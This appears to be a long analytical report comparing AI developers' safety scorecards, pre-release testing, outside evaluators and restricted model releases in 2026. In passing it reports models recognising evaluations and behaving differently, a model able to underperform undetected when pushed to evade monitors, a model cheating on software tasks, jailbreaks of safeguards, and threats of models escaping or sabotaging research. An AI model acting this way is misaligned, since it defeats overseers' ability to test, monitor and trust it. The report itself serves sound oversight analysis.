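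A larger group, the eight developers in both the July 2026 index and the transparency index, gives somewhat firmer evidence. The correlation across them is 0.79, and unrelated rankings would agree that closely less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's two ranks differ most: it is seventh of the eight in the AI Safety Index but fourth on transparency. It publishes its model's weights and a good deal about how it built the model, but almost nothing about risks.

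The ratings agree mainly on a division into tiers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of Meta in every rating except SaferAI's, where Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind, and xAI is last in all four of the ratings that include it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older comparison, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They checked six companies' policies against 42 practices that the British government recommended in October 2023. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind 75%, OpenAI 74% and Meta 48%.

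The ratings agree much less within the top tier. Anthropic ranks first in all of them except the White House study. OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind in the July 2026 index, SaferAI's scores and the White House study, but below it in AI Lab Watch, the transparency index and the British comparison. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the three companies most likely to build the next frontier system, and counting scorecards doesn't help decide which of them should go first.

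### Disagreement about the size of the gaps

Ratings that rank companies in a similar order can still disagree about how far apart they are. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, while SaferAI put the two within a point of each other. Both results make sense because the projects counted different things. SaferAI gave Meta credit for the wording of its framework. AI Lab Watch looked for evidence that a company had tested for extreme dangers and prepared for them, and found almost none at Meta.

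Anthropic's lead over xAI also varies between ratings. Its score is about twice xAI's from SaferAI, three times on transparency, four times in the July 2026 index and nine times on AI Lab Watch. Some of this variation comes from the scales themselves. A rating with many easy items gives every company a base of points, which makes the ratios smaller, while a rating that starts near zero makes them larger. Meta reached 83% of Anthropic's score in the White House study, which had many easy items, but less than a fifth on AI Lab Watch.

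### Silence and bad practice

Nearly all of these scores depend on both how many safety practices a company follows and what share of them it discloses. Suppose one company follows 20 of 30 recommended practices and discloses 90% of them, while another follows 24 and discloses 60%. The first gets 18 points and the second about 14, so the less careful company ranks higher. An outsider who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the higher-ranked company was more careful or just disclosed more.

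A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that the practice is absent when the company has little to lose by disclosing it. A program that pays outsiders to report flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that never mentions one almost certainly doesn't have one. A program for catching spies among the staff may work better if nobody outside knows the details. OpenAI, Google and Meta all got zero for this in the White House study, but those scores are weak evidence that they have no such program. A fairer scorecard would deduct more for silence about practices that need publicity than about practices that benefit from secrecy, but a yes-or-no indicator treats them alike.

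Disclosure can also improve while practice stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had disclosed nothing adequate about the security of their model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed measures against theft of their main model's weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result partly to new disclosures that companies made in response to the index. These disclosures are useful to outsiders, but the security itself may have been the same in both years.

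Ratings can differ even on a company's documented practices. The White House study gave Anthropic full marks for its program rewarding people who report flaws. In the later transparency index, this kind of program was one of only two items on which OpenAI had disclosed enough and Anthropic had not. The index's indicator was more demanding, since it required a public program that covered the company's main model. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects, so a difference in researchers probably doesn't explain the different ratings.

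The ratings share evidence as well as staff, so they are less independent than their number suggests. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its framework scores, and the institute used it to prepare material for its own reviewers. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. Its reviewers chose their own grades, but a document that SaferAI missed, or a paper that Stein-Perlman misjudged, could affect two ratings at once. Stein-Perlman also co-wrote the British comparison.

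All the projects also base their ratings on mostly the same company documents. If those documents misrepresented what a company does, the ratings would probably be wrong in the same way. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic has a better public record than xAI, and weaker evidence that its safety practice is better by a similar margin.

Legal penalties could make the frameworks more reliable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. If legal departments respond by removing specific commitments, framework scores could fall even though the remaining promises become more trustworthy.

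### From a gap in scores to a ratio of risks

Suppose the disclosure problem disappeared and every score reflected practice exactly. The scores would still not reveal how much more dangerous one developer is than another. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic is 2.33 points ahead of Mistral, the lowest-ranked company, and 0.65 points ahead of Google DeepMind. Assume that the companies build equally capable systems and that each extra point cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed share:

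| Cut in risk per point | Mistral's risk compared with Anthropic's | Google DeepMind's risk compared with Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 214 times | 4.5 times |

If each grade point halves the risk, the best developer's risk is a fifth of the worst developer's, but if each point cuts the risk by only a tenth, it is 22% lower. The grades are the same in both cases, and nobody has matched the letter grades to probabilities.

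The result also depends on the choice of scorecard. If risk is inversely proportional to the score, SaferAI's figures give a 12% chance that the threshold risk lies between Anthropic's risk and xAI's. Under the same assumption, AI Lab Watch's scores make xAI nine times as dangerous as Anthropic, and the chance rises to 35%. Anthropic ranks ahead on both scorecards, and under both, the same decision would probably be right for either developer.

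## Testing before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade for risk assessment in July 2026, but they tested their models differently. For each of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the tests the company had reported for one flagship model. These summaries and the companies' survey answers allow a closer comparison than the grades do.

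### Dangers tested

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no tests for dangerous capabilities in their flagship models. Z.ai published its model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but as evidence of skill, not as a check for danger. The other five companies reported the following:

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
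|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheming and related behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two tests, of lying and flattery |
| Manipulating people | Yes | No | Yes | Scams only | Same two tests |
| Version without refusal training | Yes | Yes | None listed | Yes | Yes |

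A "yes" can mean very different amounts of work. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7. It also tested whether the model could help someone get dangerous DNA past the screening that DNA suppliers use. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's advice on failed laboratory experiments with advice from 12 people with PhDs. xAI relied mainly on standard question sets. Its results for every danger fit on three pages of Grok 4.1's model card, while Meta's results take up more than fifty pages.

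The index's reviewers credited OpenAI with covering the broadest range of dangers, which seems inconsistent with the table. OpenAI reported no test of whether GPT-5.5 could manipulate people. Google DeepMind tested its own model for this in an experiment with human participants, and Anthropic tested its model in two simulated influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarize a country. The reviewers may have meant the number of tests within each area, since OpenAI's summary has nine entries for biology and chemistry alone.

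xAI's missing test of AI research is the most worrying gap in the table. A company that doesn't measure this ability might not notice that its model had begun to speed up the development of the next one.

The last row of the table covers how hard testers tried to find the upper limit of a model's ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals the weights or gets around the refusals can use any dangerous abilities the model has. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training. Of the five developers' summaries, only Google DeepMind's lists no such version, although the company did switch off some safety filters for outside testers.

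The companies also drew different conclusions about biological risk from similar tests. Three treated their models as dangerous without safeguards, and Google DeepMind did not. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.7 would help people make known biological weapons, so it required its stronger protections. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", and Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its early-warning threshold, because the model's instructions for critical stages were not novel or complete enough. Gemini may have been less capable, or Google DeepMind may have set a higher threshold or run less thorough tests.

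A test result also applies only to the version tested. According to the summaries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the same version they had put through final safety tests. Google DeepMind made what it called "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute credits the company with describing these changes in its documentation, but Google DeepMind acknowledged in its survey answer that the model card did not mention them.

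### Outside testers

Four companies named organizations that had tested their flagship model before release. The testers include two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among the private testers, Apollo Research looks for scheming, SecureBio covers biology and Irregular covers hacking.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
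|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | AISI | AISI, CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others |
| Deepest access | Unreleased version, with its full written reasoning | No refusal training, with written reasoning | Safety filters off | No refusal training |
| Longest access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
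| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all, some decline | Yes | Not stated |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Pre-release findings need approval | Company publishes its own summary | Not stated |
| Finished before broad internal use | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 specified no outside testers. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned none, and the other three companies made no public mention of any. Secrecy about testers is not new: in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company wrote of its outside evaluators that it preferred "not to disclose their identities".

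Anthropic ranks first in the index overall, but it revealed less about the terms of outside testing than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It named one tester and did not answer most of the survey's questions on the subject. One reviewer complained of its "minimal external footprint".

None of the four developers reported letting testers retrain the model without restrictions or read and change its internal workings, the deepest kinds of access on the survey's list. Someone who stole the model's weights could do both. The tests therefore don't show how much more dangerous a model would become if someone trained it specifically to help with an attack.

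Financial ties complicate the testers' independence. OpenAI offers its testers payment and free use of its models, though it says no payment depends on the results. It listed only three testers as having no financial ties to it: AISI, CAISI and METR. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it had limited staff time and was already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI. The two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, were therefore the only evaluators of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI described as financially independent.

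Meta's list of outside testers is longer, but one of them has a much closer tie to the company. The survey asked about organizations with no financial or governance ties to the company, but Meta first listed Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49% stake in 2025. Scale AI tested how well Muse Spark resisted harmful requests. Four of the other organizations helped Meta with work on biological risks, including designing and interpreting tests, so they were partly advisers.

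Control over publication also varies. Outside testers may freely publish findings from tests done after an OpenAI model's release, but they need the company's approval to publish findings from pre-release tests. METR has published one such pre-release report and noted that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone. Google DeepMind published its own short summaries of what testers found and had the final say on their content. Readers of these summaries can't tell whether the company left out a tester's main worry.

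The same few organizations test several companies' models. Apollo tested the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta models, and SecureBio and Irregular worked with both OpenAI and Meta. This probably brings the companies' standards closer together, since a method Apollo develops for one client can help the next. But a form of scheming that Apollo doesn't know how to detect could go undetected in all three companies' models.

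Companies also pay members of the public to find weaknesses, mostly after release. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first method that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a set on dangerous biology. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new, universal way around its safeguards. xAI's program covers ordinary software flaws but explicitly excludes the behavior of its models.

### Gaps shared by the leaders

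No company ran a human uplift trial to see whether its flagship model helps people make weapons. Such a trial can show whether a model that answers exam questions well also helps a novice do work that requires practical skill. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiment used human participants, but it measured how much the model changed their beliefs.

The companies had taken part in uplift trials before. Anthropic ran two for the earlier Opus 4.6, one of which asked PhD-level experts to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized trial since GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, coordinated and partly funded the trial.

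Time is one likely reason for the gap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, so a model would often have a successor before a laboratory trial lasting several months was finished. Companies could instead run trials on one model and use benchmark scores to argue that the next is similar, but that argument gets weaker with each new model.

None of the nine companies reported having outsiders check whether its staff ran safety tests properly and interpreted the results fairly. Illinois will require something similar from 2028. Each year, large developers will have to hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. But the auditor will check whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a company with undemanding tests could pass.

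Internal deployment is the remaining gap. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad internal use had begun. It also told the Future of Life Institute that this period matters because a model that is very good at hacking, can work alone for a long time and has the goal of escaping or sabotaging research might succeed from inside the company. OpenAI uses another model to monitor its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning.

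According to the institute's report, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. The appendix contradicts this, because Meta answered that outsiders had finished testing before broad internal use. Meta, which got a D+ for risk assessment, reported better practice on this point than OpenAI, which got a C+.

### Models released since June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have released much more capable models since the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the highest level in the company's framework, "Critical", for hacking. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below "High" for the ability to improve AI systems, but seven months later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

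For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI tested dangerous skills and safeguards, while Apollo examined the model's own conduct. AISI has since begun testing conduct too. For the GPT-5.6 system card, it tested the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again includes both kinds of test, along with an evaluation by Apollo. It also has a section on internal deployment, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

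An unusually full timeline exists for one outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions close to the planned release |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
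| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its own account |

SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's model, including one with no biological safeguards. It found that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening when OpenAI switched off the model's separate filters. The complete system did refuse, but only because the filters blocked what the model let through. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request without the filters.

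In this case, an outsider found a weakness and the developer fixed it before release. But SecureBio had only a week with the updated versions before its final report, and OpenAI launched four days after that report. That was enough time for this problem, but a finding that required retraining the model would probably have meant delaying the release.

How much testing reduces risk depends on how often the company acts on the results. Suppose a company's tests catch four out of five dangerous models. If it fixes or withholds every model it catches, it releases a fifth as many dangerous models as a similar company that doesn't test. If it acts on only half of the warnings, it releases three fifths as many.

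Anthropic named only AISI as an outside tester of Opus 4.7, but METR contributed to its latest card. That card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a METR report on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 among the card's contents. METR's involvement partly answers the complaint that Anthropic uses few outside testers.

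### Government testing

The US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By GPT-5.5, both CAISI and AISI were testing OpenAI's model for hacking abilities, and CAISI also tested its abilities in biology. OpenAI also showed AISI its unpublished policy on biological content, the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and prototypes of its safeguards. This let AISI look for weak points that an attacker would have to find by trial and error.

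Anthropic gave AISI unreleased versions of Opus 4.7 for tests of hacking and misalignment. Google DeepMind named no government tester for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it had given AISI early access to the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. Meta and xAI named none for the models in the index. A company may work with a government without announcing it, so these disclosures could be incomplete.

Government testers don't need developers' money, but they don't always publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that both governments sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an exception. Published two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, it describes attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the tests with the hacking safeguards off, so the results measure the model's capabilities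 rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

### Missing and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later. The company had called the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it released in July 2025 without a card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, and the company published the card about six weeks after the release.

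In both cases the public used a new flagship model for weeks before outsiders could read about its tests. The companies may have tested the models before release and written up the results late, but nobody outside could check. Criticism was the main consequence for both, since no American law then required such a report.

California has since required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same requirement. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the day it released each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also came out on release day, and the company added a list of mostly minor corrections two days later.

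The law still leaves room for argument about which models count as new. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that, under its safety framework, its most recent new flagship was Gemini 3 Pro. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore referred readers to the older model's report for details of the tests. This saves work if the two models are nearly the same, but the company itself decides whether they are.

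### Whether the results support the conclusions

A punctual, detailed report can still fail to show that a model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, argued this on a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, which he last updated in September 2025. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often reported that a model had scored well on tests of dangerous abilities, then concluded that it was not too dangerous without explaining why. He also thought they did too little to bring out the models' full abilities during testing. Readers need to know which result would have led the company to a different conclusion, and ideally the company should commit to it before running the test.

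The three leading developers all concluded in their 2026 reports that their flagship models were below the danger threshold for automating AI research, but they used different evidence. OpenAI relied on four sets of tasks, including 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Google DeepMind used a public set of seven research tasks, left out two that needed internet access, and compared the average score with a warning threshold. Anthropic ran similar tasks but did not base its decision on them. Instead, it looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, and a senior safety officer judged from daily work at the company that the model could not replace its researchers.

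Google DeepMind's reasoning is the easiest for an outsider to check, but five tasks are weak evidence about AI research as a whole. Anthropic's evidence bears more directly on the question but is much harder to check, because it depends on the judgment of one person at a company that wants to release the model. In a section of his review headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, says Anthropic handled the issue badly in its latest one.

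Mowshowitz still finds Anthropic's cards more informative than OpenAI's. In *GPT-5.6*, he called that model's card "a light read" that lacked much of what Anthropic normally includes. A company that publishes more detail may attract more specific complaints, because critics have more to examine.

Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested and to let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If Mythos behaves better when it suspects a test, the results make it look safer than it is. A developer that never checked for test awareness would have published a more reassuring report.

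Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. This makes a low score on these tests less reassuring, although it doesn't show that the model does badly on purpose unprompted. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

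## Staged, restricted and open release

A model's release is when outsiders can see most clearly whether its developer acts on test results. Keeping a finished model from most customers loses the company sales and gives its rivals time to catch up, so it is better evidence of care than a safety framework, which costs almost nothing to write. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot each limited a new model because of its hacking ability. But the US government was responsible for some of these limits, so those are weaker evidence of a company's own care.

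### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted the industry to have time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and one in the video software FFmpeg was 16, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

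Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a group that includes Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million for open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class safely at scale, according to WaveSpeedAI.

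Anthropic made this decision itself. The software developer Simon Willison supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others were less sure. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion about whether the talk around Mythos was hype or marketing. Commenters recalled GPT-2, an earlier model that OpenAI had announced but held back over safety concerns. Another skeptic suggested that Mythos might be extremely expensive and not especially good at anything else.

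Anthropic got publicity, and a company gives up little by withholding a model that few customers could afford. But OpenBSD and FFmpeg are open source, so outsiders could check the flaws themselves. Two months later, the US government also treated models of this class as a security risk.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of this class with safeguards, to the public. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, to trusted organizations. Three days later, the US government banned anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not separate citizens from other users, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

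The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the order as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge who was right.

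The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic wanted a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It also supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

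Anthropic chose to release Fable 5, the government stopped it, and the two then worked out its return. This is mixed evidence about how careful Anthropic is. The company had added safeguards it had no commercial need for, but another company got around them within days.

On 26 June OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners, each approved by the US government. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review before release. The approved organizations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

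OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The administration then approved a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the public rollout began on 9 July.

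OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but the government had forced its main rival's model offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence that it was being careful. Its objection to the process is not good evidence of carelessness either, because Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, also wanted more consistent rules.

The government's concern was hacking, but Sol also had another problem that the limits did not address. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Restricting who can use a model makes misuse harder, but it helps much less if the model itself behaves badly, because the developer's staff and trusted partners are still using it.

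### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible", after it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), from the German-language site KIberblick, reports that Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models. Google made the decision itself, partly because of the government testing.

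Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that with its guardrails off, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities, 54.8% on a test of exploiting flaws and 71.0% on a test of patching them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reported that Google opened the model on 10 November to businesses, paying developers, and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the US.

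The company had done the same with its previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September and released more widely on 13 October. Some defenders had access to Argon even earlier. The security company Wiz used it on 19 August to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not limit the risk by choosing its users and instead tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Before release, it removed hacking material from the training data and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept general coding skills. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quoted the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

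A version without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3 that it would have made without them.

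Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called the company's account of the cuts unusually frank for a model launch, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were available. Outsiders can now test the released model, but not the stronger version Moonshot compared it with. Those with the expertise and computing power can also train hacking skills back into the released model.

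### Three ways to release a model

| Route | Who gets the model | What the developer can do afterwards | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-user program | Vetted organizations, often with weaker safeguards | Monitor use and withdraw access | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Public access with safeguards | The public or paying customers | Monitor use, repair safeguards, suspend the model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
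| Open weights | Anyone, including people who remove the safeguards | Publish a new version, but not recall the old one | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral |

Developers often combine these routes. Moonshot also offers K3.1 Pro through its own apps, where it can monitor users. Anthropic uses the first two routes for the same model. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, refuses high-risk requests in hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted users, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

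Claw Times reported that OpenAI divided access to GPT-5.5 into three tiers. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more finely adjusted ones that allowed work such as analyzing malware. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to organizations that protect critical infrastructure, which could use it to simulate attacks on their own systems.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* has more than 650 partners. It requires background checks and lets partners give access only to their internal security teams. Partners must track what their employees do with the model and may not share or resell access.

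A larger program helps more defenders but is harder to keep secure. If each partner independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one failure would be 2% with 20 partners and 48% with 650. Google could cut off a partner once it noticed the problem, so a failure would be less serious than publishing the weights.

After Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5, the same ability to intervene let Anthropic switch the model off, improve the safeguards and bring it back. If Moonshot learned of a similar problem in K3.1 Pro, it could fix its own service and publish new weights, but anyone who had downloaded the old ones could keep using them.

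### How long a restriction lasts

GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon each became widely available 13 days after being announced. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5. In all four cases, the developer ended the restriction on ordinary users before any open-weight model was likely to catch up.

The restriction on versions with weaker safeguards can last much longer, because the developer may never release them. Open-weight models limit how long this restriction is useful. Once one is equally good at hacking, an attacker no longer needs to get into a trusted-user program or around anyone's safeguards. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from about three months, Raschka's figure for the best of them on 3 December 2026, to ten months.

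However, flaws that defenders fix in the meantime stay fixed. If a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fixed a fifth of the remaining ones each month, about 910 would be left after 13 days, 510 after three months and 130 after nine months. A restriction therefore helps much more if the lag is nine months than if it is three, but only if defenders use the time well.

These estimates of the lag measure general ability, and the lag for hacking may be different. The Center for AI Safety's early July newsletter reported that the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool with hacking abilities equal to those of Mythos, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The announcement did not include a release of weights. Moonshot says that its open model, K3.1 Pro, is still behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was comparing it with the models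 available in October. K3.1 Pro could be behind those and still match Mythos Preview, which was announced in April.

Filtering like Moonshot's can lengthen the lag only if other open-weight developers do it too. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than K3.1 Pro. Attackers can download whichever model is best at hacking, so here too the least careful developer matters most.

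### The case for open weights

Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security because more organizations can use them to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a serious argument, since trusted-user programs favor large, well-connected organizations. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used code may need the help as much as a bank does, but is less likely to pass a background check or even know about the program.

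A single US government order suspended Fable 5 for every customer for 19 days, including defenders in allied countries. An organization running a downloaded model on its own computers would not have lost access. This may be a good reason for users outside the United States to prefer an open model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

Open weights also allow more thorough outside research. Anyone with the necessary equipment can retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become, or examine its internal workings, which no company in the AI Safety Index reported letting its outside testers do.

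But an open release also gives attackers everything it gives defenders, with no monitoring of how they use it. The owners of the neglected systems that Moonshot wants to help are also the slowest to install fixes. An open release makes the world safer from hacking only if the additional defenders fix flaws faster than the additional attackers exploit them, and the evidence from these releases is not enough to tell whether they do. The argument for open release is weaker for biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed with a software update.

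In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google promises to work with leaders of the open-weight community on balancing open access and security. Open and closed developers thus disagree partly about which abilities are too dangerous to share. Moonshot filters its training data, which shows that even a company committed to openness may hold some abilities back.

### Care, business model or capability

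Anthropic looked much more careful than its rivals in April 2026, possibly because they had no model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview to restrict. A better comparison is what those rivals did once they had such models.

At the start of September, Google had still not released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, and its best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index, Fortune (2026) reported. But Google did have specialized hacking models, and it restricted access to them. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, according to Google DeepMind (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, scored 86.2% on a test of finding flaws in code, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google offered it through an early access program for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology companies.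 When Google later had a leading flagship, it also gave defenders access to that model first.

OpenAI likewise had its tiers for GPT-5.5 before the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. All three leading developers therefore chose to restrict their most permissive hacking tools to vetted users. This suggests that much of the difference between them in the spring came from capability, and that their practices became more similar as their models' capabilities did.

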